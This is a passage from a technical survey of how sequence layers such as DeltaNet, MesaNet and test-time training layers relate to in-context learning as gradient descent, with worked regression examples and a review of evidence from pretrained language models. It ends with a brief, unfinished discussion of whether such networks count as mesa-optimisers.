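The three regression pairs from the section on constructions, $(1,0) \to 2$, $(0,1) \to -1$ and $(1,1) \to 1$, illustrate the delta rule. With $\beta = 0.5$ and weights starting at zero, the first pair moves the weights to $(1, 0)$ and the second to $(1, -0.5)$. The model then predicts 0.5 for the third input, and the error of 0.5 moves the weights to $(1.25, -0.25)$. With these weights, the prediction for the query $(2,1)$ is 2.25.

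If we swap the last two pairs, the weights $(1,0)$ already fit $(1,1) \to 1$, so the second step leaves them unchanged. The third step moves them to $(1, -0.5)$, and the prediction is 1.5. The answers from linear attention and least squares don't depend on the order. Depending on order is a defect in regression, where the order carries no information, but a rule that favours the latest pair may suit text better, because later statements often replace earlier ones.

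A delta-rule step multiplies the error on the current pair by $1 - \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2$. It removes the error completely when $\beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2 = 1$ and makes it larger when the product exceeds 2. Longhorn avoids such overshooting because its second loss term keeps the new state close to the old one. Solving for the minimum gives the delta rule again, with the step size

$$\frac{\beta_{t,j}}{1 + \beta_{t,j}\lVert k_t \rVert^2}$$

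for entry $j$ of the value, which shrinks as keys get longer. With $\beta = 1$, it is 1/2 for the first two regression inputs and 1/3 for the third, and the final prediction is 2 in the original order and 1.5 in the other. Longhorn's released implementation uses a cheaper approximation of this update.

DeltaNet can correct a single association but cannot clear its memory quickly, while Mamba-2 can only fade everything at once. Gated DeltaNet can both correct single associations and fade the whole memory. Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, refines it by giving every entry of the key its own forget factor. For some years, slow computation limited the use of these layers, because each step depends on the state left by the previous one and graphics processors work efficiently only on large batches of independent operations. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found a way to compute a whole chunk of delta-rule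 steps with a few matrix products.

Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate erasing from writing. Their layer reads the old content with one version of the key, $e_t$, and writes along another, $k_t$. In their tests with 1.3 billion parameters, it did better overall than Gated DeltaNet, KDA and two Mamba versions, especially at retrieving items from long contexts. But the update is no longer a plain gradient step on a squared error, because such a step reads and writes along the same vector. They still derive it from an inner objective, which has the form

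$$\lVert S - \bar S \rVert^2 - 2\langle S, U\rangle,$$

where $\bar S$ is the faded state and $U$ the change that the layer makes to it. The minimum lies at $\bar S + U$ whatever $U$ is, so any update at all has an objective of this kind. As with Dherin and colleagues' weight updates, the optimisation view is informative only when it fixes the loss before looking at the update.

### Small networks as the inner model

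Test-time training originally meant adapting a trained model to unusual inputs by training it further on them without labels. Sun and colleagues turned the idea into a sequence layer in which a linear model or a small MLP replaces the state matrix. The layer trains this inner model to map keys to values, then applies it to the query.

To save time, such layers usually compute the gradients for a whole chunk of tokens at the same starting weights. A layer with a linear inner model would take the single batch step of the original construction if one chunk held all three regression pairs, and would be DeltaNet if each chunk held one token. Huang and colleagues report that one-token chunks give the most accurate models but are too slow for large-scale training.

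Titans adds momentum, so each update also includes a decaying sum of earlier gradients. The later Atlas fits the inner model to a sliding window of recent tokens instead of only the newest. Huang and colleagues' layer adds momentum to the delta rule at every token, using a new algorithm that makes the layer fast enough to train. The layer improved on Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 at 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

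### The mesa-layer

All of these layers take small steps. Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer in 2023 to output the best linear fit to the entire context at every position. In the version with forgetting, its objective is

$$\mathcal L_t(S) = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \zeta_{ti}\, \lVert v_i - S k_i \rVert^2 + \frac12 \operatorname{tr}(S \Lambda S^\top).$$

The weight $\zeta_{ti}$ is the write strength $\beta_i$ multiplied by all forget factors since token $i$, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of penalties. The minimum has a closed form, so the output is

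$$o_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t, \qquad\text{with}\qquad G_t = \sum_{i \le t} \zeta_{ti}\, v_i k_i^\top \quad\text{and}\quad H_t = \sum_{i \le t} \zeta_{ti}\, k_i k_i^\top .$$

For each new token, the layer multiplies both matrices by $\gamma_t$ and adds the token's product, scaled by $\beta_t$. Because the loss is quadratic, $G_t$ and $H_t$ contain all the information about past tokens needed to compute the solution, so the layer does not have to store individual tokens.

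The 2023 version computed the inverse recursively. Without forgetting, let $R_t = (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which Akyürek and colleagues' second construction also relies on, gives

$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1}k_t k_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1} k_t}, \qquad R_0 = \Lambda^{-1}.$$

Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, proved that this recursion is equivalent to a delta rule in which a matrix replaces the step size:

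$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,\frac{(R_{t-1}k_t)^\top}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t}.$$

On the regression data with $\Lambda = I$, the first two steps match those of the delta rule at rate 0.5. The third moves the weights only to $(1.125, -0.375)$, because the layer has already processed one example in each direction. In the other order, the last pair $(0,1) \to -1$ moves the weights from $(1,0)$ to the same point. This step lowers the second weight and raises the first, which helps preserve the earlier fit to $(1,1)$. An ordinary delta-rule step would leave the first weight unchanged, because it changes the weights only along the current key.

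The mesa-layer predicts 1.875 for $(2,1)$ in both orders. This is below the exact answer of 3 because the penalty is strong for only three examples. DeltaNet's prediction of 2.25 was closer, but by luck. With a weaker penalty, $\Lambda = 0.01\,I$, the mesa-layer predicts 2.98. Its predictions are optimal for its own objective, which need not be the right one for the data.

The recursion must process tokens one at a time, and it breaks down when the layer uses a forget factor $\gamma$. Forgetting shrinks the penalty along with the old data, so in any direction without new keys the entries of $R_t$ grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per token. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a thousand tokens multiply them by more than $10^{22}$. At 400 million parameters, the recursive layer trained about ten times more slowly than the layers it was compared with, and its perplexity was about 23% higher because it could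 not use forget gates.

### MesaNet and conjugate gradients

*MesaNet* (2025) keeps the objective and changes the solver. It never forms the inverse. For each query, it solves the linear system

$$(H_t + \Lambda)\,x = q_t$$

and outputs $G_t x$. The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which improves $x$ step by step and chooses each search direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. Apart from rounding errors, it reaches the exact solution in at most as many steps as $x$ has entries. In the regression example without a penalty, starting from $x = 0$, the first step gives a prediction of 2.14 and the second gives exactly 3.

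The main computation in each step is the product of $H_t$ with the search direction $p$, $H_t p = \sum_i \zeta_{ti}\, k_i (k_i^\top p)$. This is linear attention with the keys as values and $p$ as the query, so existing fast code for linear attention can compute it for many positions at once. Von Oswald and colleagues' multi-layer construction also prepares the query iteratively, but it needs a separate layer for each iteration, while MesaNet runs them all in one layer.

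With $k$ solver steps, the layer does roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as linear attention. Generation slows by less than a factor of $k$ because moving data through memory takes most of the time. The designers describe the solver as numerically stable however much the layer forgets, but Tumma and colleagues call the conjugate gradient steps prone to numerical instability during training.

### MesaNet as a language model

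The largest MesaNet had a billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and other documents, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The competing models had the same overall architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. This makes the comparison fairer than most, although the shared architecture may not be the best one for recurrent layers.

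MesaNet's average perplexity over six text collections was 13.79, compared with 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, 14.05 for DeltaNet and 14.58 for Mamba-2. MesaNet did about as well as the Transformer. Solving the inner problem exactly, rather than taking a single gradient step as Gated DeltaNet does, lowered perplexity by less than 1%.

The recurrent models predicted the early tokens of a text better than the Transformer did and the late ones worse, which perplexity doesn't show. Most of them lost their advantage after about 64 tokens, but MesaNet kept it beyond 512. The benchmark scores below are averages over several tasks, and higher is better. Recall means answering questions about facts in the prompt. The reasoning tasks are those on which seeing more of the text helps. In the scrambling task, the model has to restore jumbled words after 100 examples.

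| Sequence layer | Recall | Reasoning | Word scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention (Transformer) | 52.27 | 45.54 | 6.98 |
| MesaNet | 41.79 | 45.03 | 10.10 |
| DeltaNet | 40.46 | 43.86 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.54 | 44.84 | 8.90 |
| Mamba-2 | 37.67 | 41.62 | 4.19 |

MesaNet scored highest among the recurrent models on recall but remained more than ten points behind the Transformer. A better optimiser can't close this gap on its own, because the state matrix has a fixed size. MesaNet beat the Transformer at unscrambling words from examples, but not at translating from examples. Unscrambling is closer to learning a rule than recall is.

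The designers used 30 solver steps during training. Using fewer steps for all heads at inference time made predictions worse, mostly for later tokens. When each head instead stopped once its error fell below a fixed threshold, about nine steps on average were enough to match the results with 30. The number of steps needed varied widely between heads. In most layers, one or two heads had systems whose condition number grew with the length of the text, and these heads often forgot almost nothing. The other heads' systems remained easy to solve as the text grew.

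### Does a better inner fit make a better model?

If these layers work because they fit keys to values, a better fit should give better predictions. MesaNet's results are consistent with this, but the gains are small. Other methods compromise between one gradient step and an exact solution, and need less computation than the exact solution. Tumma and colleagues, for example, keep only the diagonal of $H_t$ and use it to give each key entry its own step size. They report consistent gains in recall and language modelling for models with up to a billion parameters.

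*OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer that learns its step sizes as it processes text. At 340 million parameters, the layer improved recall by 32% over DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion, it cut the share of inner error that remains after a write from 0.432 to 0.265, but perplexity and common-sense reasoning stayed level with DeltaNet.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, go further and reject the idea that the inner loop memorises pairs of keys and values. They studied LaCT, a test-time training layer for language and for rendering a scene from new viewpoints, and ViTTT, a layer for classifying images. Four observations do not fit the memorisation view:

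- Taking more inner gradient steps at inference time usually lowered the inner loss but made the predictions steadily worse.
- Models retrained with gradient *ascent* on the inner loss worked about as well as the originals, although the inner loss rose.
- In LaCT's view-rendering model, queries and keys had clearly different distributions, so the layer applied its inner model to inputs unlike those it had fitted.
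- Using the key in place of the query changed the results very little.

They then simplified the layers one component at a time until only linear attention was left.

| Version | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | New viewpoints (dB, higher is better) | Images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
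| Only the last inner layer changes | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Plain linear attention performed almost as well as the original layers, and the best version updated only the last layer of the inner network. Most of the machinery meant to improve memorisation therefore contributed little. The main exception in language modelling was a step that equalises the strength of each gradient in all directions. Removing it raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80.

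The four observations are not equally strong evidence. The ascent result is the most striking, but both layers use a dot product as their inner loss. Reversing the gradient of $-\langle f(k), v\rangle$ is equivalent to replacing $v$ with $-v$, so training can undo the reversal by flipping the sign of the value projection. With the delta rule's squared error, ascent would multiply the error on each pair by $1 + \beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, whatever the values. The experiment therefore does not test DeltaNet or MesaNet.

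Using keys as queries is also compatible with in-context regression, since von Oswald and colleagues' one-step construction has $W_K = W_Q$. A simple explanation for the harm from extra steps, which Liu and colleagues give themselves, is that the slow weights had adapted to a different number of steps. MesaNet, trained with an almost exact solver, gets worse with *fewer* steps. Liu and colleagues' results are still good evidence that, in layers like LaCT, the inner loss does not predict how well the model works.

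### What the reduction to linear attention proves

Liu and colleagues also prove that many test-time training layers are a form of linear attention. Suppose the inner network is $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all layers before the last and the last layer $W$ has no bias. Each gradient step adds a product of two vectors to $W$, so after $t$ tokens the output is

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\, \phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t),$$

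where $g_i$ is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. The features $\phi_i(k_i)$ take the place of keys, the vectors $g_i$ that of values, and $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$ that of the query. Momentum only changes the weight of each $g_i$. The theorem covers inner losses of any form, and Liu and colleagues expect it to apply to Titans and Atlas as well, although they did not test those. It excludes inner networks with a non-linear last layer, and their analysis leaves aside methods that train the inner model on the final task loss.

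The identity is exact, but it holds whether or not the layer learns. With a squared-error loss, $g_i$ is proportional to $v_i - f_i(k_i)$, the current inner model's error on pair $i$. These "values" depend on all earlier inputs, unlike those of ordinary linear attention. DeltaNet also fits the formula, with the corrected errors as its values, and it still performs gradient descent on a squared error.

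Ordinary training has the same form. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from the known fact that a linear layer trained by gradient descent computes

$$W_T\,q = W_0\,q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,(x_t^\top q), \qquad v_t = -\eta_t \nabla_{y_t} \mathcal{L},$$

where $x_t$ are the layer's inputs during training and $y_t$ its outputs. This is linear attention over the training data. If a reduction to linear attention showed that nothing is learning, it would show the same for the training of every neural network. Schlegel and colleagues even use the correspondence in the other direction: they turn the updates of DeltaNet and MesaNet into optimisers for conventional networks, which compete with Muon.

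*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. It describes a model together with its training as a set of optimisation problems, ordered by how often each one updates its parameters. Training a linear-attention layer by gradient descent has two levels. The inner level updates the state matrix at every token, with the negative dot product as its loss, and the outer level updates the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. If the outer optimiser uses momentum, the momentum term adds another level, a memory that compresses past gradients. The paper defines in-context learning as a property of any system with several such levels, and treats pre-training as in-context learning with the whole dataset as the context.

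The two papers disagree more about the meaning of "learning" than about facts. Behrouz and colleagues define learning as "the process for acquiring effective and useful memory", and a layer can meet that definition even if its slow weights have adapted to gradient ascent. Liu and colleagues test a narrower claim, that the layer stores values under keys and later retrieves them. The broad definition has led to new designs, including Hope, a model that learns to modify its own update rule. But that definition counts plain linear attention as an optimiser even when its weights are random, so no experiment on a trained network could contradict it.

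### Delta-rule layers in released models

Several models with public weights use the delta rule. The Kimi Team introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in *Kimi Linear* (2025) and released trained models that use it. According to a summary of the paper, these models have three KDA layers for every full-attention layer, need 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and decode six times as fast at a context of a million tokens.

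The design has since spread to larger models. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers in Kimi K3. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 KDA layers and changes only the type of attention in the other 24. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, also combines KDA with attention. The Qwen team published fast code for Gated DeltaNet in April 2026 (cited in *FlashQLA*, 2026).

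In the Kimi models, most sequence layers take a gradient step on a squared error for every token. The other layers use attention, which makes up for the weak recall of a fixed-size state. The developers wrote the gradient step into the code, so the models did not have to learn gradient descent in training.

### Installed and discovered optimisers

A DeltaNet layer with random weights takes the same kind of gradient step as a trained one, so finding such a step in a trained DeltaNet is not evidence that training produced it. In von Oswald and colleagues' regression experiments, by contrast, training could have produced many other matrices, most of which would not have reduced the error on the examples in the prompt.

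In a designed layer, training determines the problem that the layer solves. In *MesaNet*, the slow weights set the keys, values, query, forgetting and penalties. These settings determine which features of the text the inner model should predict, from which other features, and how much old data should count. The designers fixed the rest: a linear model, a squared error and a conjugate gradient solver. The paper relates the layer to mesa-optimisation on this basis, noting that training discovers the inner objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

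Even the objective is only partly learned. The learned keys and values can make a head's regression problem about grammar, names or position in the text, but the loss is always weighted squared error. The condition numbers differ between heads, which suggests that training gives them quite different problems but doesn't show what those problems are about.

Linear attention is a mixed case because the architecture supplies the sum $\sum v_i k_i^\top$, but training has to find the keys and values that turn it into a gradient step on the task's own loss. More of GD++ comes from training, because no single layer's update rule contains the algorithm.

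## Evidence from pretrained language models

The small networks learned to fit number pairs because their training data consisted of such problems. Language models train on ordinary text, and researchers disagree about whether they too run gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. The main evidence that they do comes from comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning, the further training of a model's weights on examples of a task. The similarities are weak, and untrained networks show some of them too. The best-known objections apply mainly to the claim that in-context learning works like fine-tuning the whole model. They apply much less to the claim that the model runs a small internal regression like the one in the earlier experiments. Nobody appears to have tested directly for such a regression in a pretrained model with linear attention.

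### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that GPT-style models fine-tune themselves implicitly as they read examples. They started from the identity that Schlegel and colleagues also use, in which a linear layer trained by gradient descent computes linear attention over its training data, with error signals as the values. Dai and colleagues applied it in reverse. Let $X'$ contain the tokens of the examples and $X$ those of the query text. Without the softmax, an attention head outputs

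$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q .$$

The first term is what the head would compute with no examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning), and the second has the form of a weight update. The values $W_V x'_i$ take the place of the error signals, so Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients".

This algebra works for a linear-attention head with any weights. In a trained layer, the error signals come from the derivative of a loss, but here there is no loss. By contrast, von Oswald and colleagues choose the values in their construction to equal prediction errors on the examples. The "initial weights" $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ are also unusual because they change with the query text.

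The case therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets. Four cover the sentiment or subjectivity of sentences (SST2, SST5, MR and Subj), one covers news topics (AGNews), and one covers whether a passage supports a claim (CB). Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices on the same examples, in the same order, with one gradient step per example. They list the shared examples, the shared order and the restriction to keys and values as similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning, but these follow from how they set up the fine-tuning.

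| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention weights within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

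The first measure is the share of test items fixed by fine-tuning (wrong without examples, right after fine-tuning) that the model also got right with examples in the prompt. On SST2, this share was 91.8% for the smaller model. But that model classified 92.7% of all SST2 items correctly with examples in the prompt, so we would expect a share of about that size whatever the mechanism. On SST5, the share was well above the overall accuracy (66.7% against 45.0%), though the items that a little fine-tuning can fix are probably the easier ones.

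A cosine similarity of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. In the single-layer regression experiments, the similarity was almost 1. Random changes are also a weak baseline, because fine-tuning and in-context learning use the same examples and both improve the predictions. Their effects may therefore be more similar to each other than to random changes, even if the two methods work differently. In-context learning also had a much larger effect on SST2, where it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, while fine-tuning raised it to 73.9%.

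As further support, Dai and colleagues added a momentum term to attention, by analogy with gradient descent. In a model with 350 million weights, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the added term gives recent tokens more weight, and they note that earlier work had already found that this helps language models.

### Untrained networks get similar scores

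Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before computing the changes. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and add two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes are

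$$\frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. This is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The third measure has a related problem. It compares attention weights, so two procedures that barely change the model will look alike. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in these weights. They also ran the test on networks that had never been trained. Such networks can't learn in context, so any similarity they show must have another cause. The table gives averages over five of the datasets, using the corrected measures.

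| Network | Attention outputs | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.086 | 0.220 |
| Random weights, but trained embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.088 | 0.150 |

Training made no difference to the scores for attention outputs. The trained model scored higher on average for attention weights, mainly because of SST5 (0.31 against 0.05), so the result is less one-sided than the paper's abstract suggests.

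### Whole-model gradients and layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference, which they call layer causality. When a model reads examples, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on the layers above it, because backpropagation carries the error down from the loss at the top. It is not obvious how a layer could get information from the layers above it in a single forward pass.

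They therefore designed a variant of gradient descent that respects the restriction. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, computes the loss of that prediction, and updates only that layer. Averaged over six datasets, the similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and part of the rise may be due to the variant's gradients, which are much larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

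"Gradient descent" means two things in this literature. Dai and colleagues meant gradients with respect to the Transformer's own weights, which Deutch and colleagues call the strong correspondence. In the regression experiments, the gradient is taken with respect to the weights of a small linear model fitted to the examples, and an attention layer can compute it without information from later layers. The results of Deutch and colleagues therefore count against implicit fine-tuning but do not rule out a small internal regression.

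### What a network can do and what pretraining produces

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some Transformer weights can simulate gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining on text leads to such weights. The constructions prove only the first claim. Training did find such weights in the small-network experiments, but each training sequence followed one fixed hidden rule, unlike text.

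Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed matrices with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. At that model's width, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas far fewer of LLaMA's entries are close to zero. This difference is weak evidence, because linear attention can compute the same function with dense matrices if one rotates the space in which the tokens are represented and adjusts the matrices to match. Counting the independent directions that the matrices use would be a better test than counting zeros.

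They also observed that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, kept about the same in-context accuracy between training steps 310,000 and 380,000 while its weights continued to change. They conclude that a proof for one particular setting of the weights cannot explain in-context learning in real models. That is fair, although many different settings of the weights can implement the same algorithm, as the rotation example shows.

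### The order of the examples

The order of the examples affects a language model's in-context predictions but not the result of batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied far more with in-context learning than after fine-tuning on those examples. GPT-J and Qwen-7B behaved similarly. Two algorithms that always give the same output must be equally sensitive to order, so in-context learning in these models is not batch gradient descent.

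However, as Deutch and colleagues point out, online gradient descent does depend on the order of the examples, and Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned one example at a time. Research on small networks gives the same reason for caution. Ding and colleagues proved that a stack of constructed layers converges to online gradient descent under a causal mask, which language models also use.

Shen and colleagues also tested two optimisers that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and again found less sensitivity to order than with in-context learning. But they trained for 200 passes and measured only every 20, whereas a model that reads its prompt once should be compared with a single pass. Repeated passes tend to remove the effect of order. In the three-pair regression example, swapping the last two pairs changes the prediction from 3 to 2 after one online pass, but both orders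 give 3 after a second pass.

How the order of examples affects a model's answers is more informative than how much it affects them. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line it fell on. When the labels strictly alternated, the model gave every query the next label in the alternation, even if the prompt had already given that number pair the other label. Online gradient descent on a linear classifier would favour recent examples, but it would not ignore the numbers. The model had found a different rule that also predicted the next token. With longer repeating patterns the effect was small or absent, so we can't infer from this result which algorithm the model uses when the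 labels follow no pattern.

### Direct comparisons with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's predictions when given examples in the prompt with its predictions after fine-tuning, on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE (a second test of whether one text implies another). They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where the small-network studies suggest an internal model might be. In-context learning was more accurate in most settings and improved faster as examples were added. The ten most probable tokens differed more between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. The gap between the methods was about the same in models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

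However, when Shen and colleagues compared versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths, most pairs also shared few of their top tokens. Low overlap can therefore occur even when both models were trained by gradient descent. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning for 200 passes on at most eight examples risks overfitting. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on AGNews rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512, and its accuracy on SST-2 rose from 49% to 75%.

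They attribute the advantage of in-context learning to the model recognising the task and drawing on what it already knows. For example, given the prompt "Norway → Oslo, Peru → Lima, Kenya →", regression on the two examples could not produce "Nairobi" unless the weights already contained the answer. The examples mainly show that the task is to name the capital. The regression tasks do not test this kind of recognition and recall, because the form of the task is always the same and the prompt contains all the information needed. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in larger language models depends mainly on function-vector heads. These attention heads pass on a compact representation of the task, much like the task vector in Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuit. The same work suggests that induction heads may develop into function-vector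 heads during training.

The made-up labels in Confavreux and colleagues' task remove most of this prior knowledge. On the same examples in the same order, in-context learning and fine-tuning of Llama3-8B reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but they generalised differently. With few examples, in-context learning tended to extend a label along rows and columns of numbers it had already seen. It also favoured boundaries near the diagonal, as if the rule were which number is larger. Fine-tuning had a weaker bias towards the diagonal. It pushed the model's internal representations of all inputs into two groups, one per label, while in-context learning kept them varied. The biases also appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models.

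This is better evidence against implicit fine-tuning than the earlier comparisons, because the two methods reach the same accuracy in visibly different ways. A small internal classifier could still explain the in-context results if its inputs were features the model had learned in pretraining, such as which of two numbers is larger. The preference for the diagonal would then come from the features rather than the learning rule.

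### Context as an implicit weight change

Dherin and colleagues' identity, which moves the effect of the context into the first weights of the MLP, also applies to Transformers with softmax. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query without the context, and $a + \delta$ the output with it. If the next layer multiplies by $W$, the smallest weight change that reproduces the effect of the context is

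$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad\text{since}\qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta .$$

For example, take $W = (2, 3)$, $a = (1,0)$ and $\delta = (0,1)$. The output is 2 without the context and 5 with it. Changing the weights to $(5, 3)$ also gives 5 without the context. The same calculation works when the context makes the answer worse.

The weight change also depends on the query. If another query has $a = (0,1)$ and the same $\delta$, the new weights must be $(2, 6)$. By contrast, gradient descent on a set of examples produces one new set of weights for all queries. Linear attention comes closer to this because its state matrix is the same for all queries, but that is also true when the network is untrained.

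Dherin and colleagues also ran experiments to show that the implicit changes can amount to learning. In a Transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes reduced the test loss much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, the changes did not stabilise as the context grew. All of these networks were trained on regression, where there is other evidence for gradient descent. The identity can therefore be used to measure what a context does to a language model, but it can't by itself show whether the model has learned an optimiser.

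### Surprising examples and error signals

A gradient step on a squared error is larger when the prediction is further off. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for this pattern in language models using a known effect from psychology. People who have just heard "Alice gave a book to Bob" become more likely to use that structure themselves, rather than the structure of "Alice gave Bob a book". The effect is stronger when the structure they heard is unusual for the verb, which psychologists have taken as a sign that people learn from prediction errors.

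In tests with 22 verbs, versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 showed the same pattern, more strongly in the larger models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. This is some of the better behavioural evidence for a learning process in pretrained models, because the task is natural and nobody trained the models for it.

But gradient descent is only one kind of error-driven learning, and a Bayesian learner would react similarly. Suppose its beliefs about a verb are equivalent to having seen one structure nine times and the other once. Another example of the common structure raises that structure's estimated frequency from 90% to 90.9%, while an example of the rare one lowers it from 90% to 81.8%.

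The same three researchers later searched for the error signal inside Llama models. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), they recorded the model's activations after several sentences with the same verb and structure, averaged them into a "steering vector", and added this vector to the activations for a new sentence without any context. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 15 onwards pushed the model towards the structure in the original sentences. But the effect of surprise was missing, since verbs that usually take a structure pushed the model towards it more strongly than verbs that rarely do.

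Zhou and colleagues then looked in the vectors for the difference between the verb's usual preference and the structure that had occurred. They could read this difference from the vectors, and changing it shifted the model's later preferences as expected under error-driven learning. But the unedited vectors did not produce error-driven behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the difference to learn. One vector from one position may also miss part of the process, and the measured difference partly reflects which structure occurred rather than how surprising it was.

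### Linear-attention and hybrid language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention with suitable weights can combine these answers much as REINFORCE does. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement-learning method that gives higher-scoring actions more influence on the update. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so the result, like earlier constructions, mainly shows what attention can do.

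All the pretrained models in the experiments above use softmax attention. Models with linear layers would be easier to test, because their state matrix has a known form and researchers can change its contents. No published study appears to have used such changes to test whether a pretrained linear-attention or hybrid language model fits a regression to the examples in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues removed the earliest linear layer and showed that hybrids need it to look up list entries, but this did not identify the algorithm the layer helps carry out. MesaNet's results on text don't answer the question either, because its designers built the solver in.

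A suitable experiment would change one stored value and check whether the answers to other queries change. If a researcher replaces the stored 15 with 20 in the list 2 → 6, 5 → 15, 4 →, a model that just looks up matching entries would change only its answer for the input 5. A least-squares fit through the origin would raise the slope from 3 to 3.86 and the prediction for 4 from 12 to about 15.4. A delta-rule layer has its update built in, so for such a layer the experiment would instead test whether training had found keys and values that make the update solve the task in the prompt.

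## What the findings imply for mesa-optimisation and inner alignment

The regression studies are good evidence that training can produce a network that runs an optimisation algorithm. Whether such a network is a mesa-optimiser under the 2019 definition depends on how many optimisation steps it takes and how literally one reads the requirement that it represent its objective. But its objective is only to fit the numbers in its input, so it lacks most of what makes mesa-optimisers a safety concern.

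### One layer against the definition

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through a set of candidates for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimiser must also be produced by training. In the regression studies, the candidates are linear maps from inputs to targets, and the score is the squared error on the examples in the context.

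| Network | Search | Objective | Source of the optimiser |
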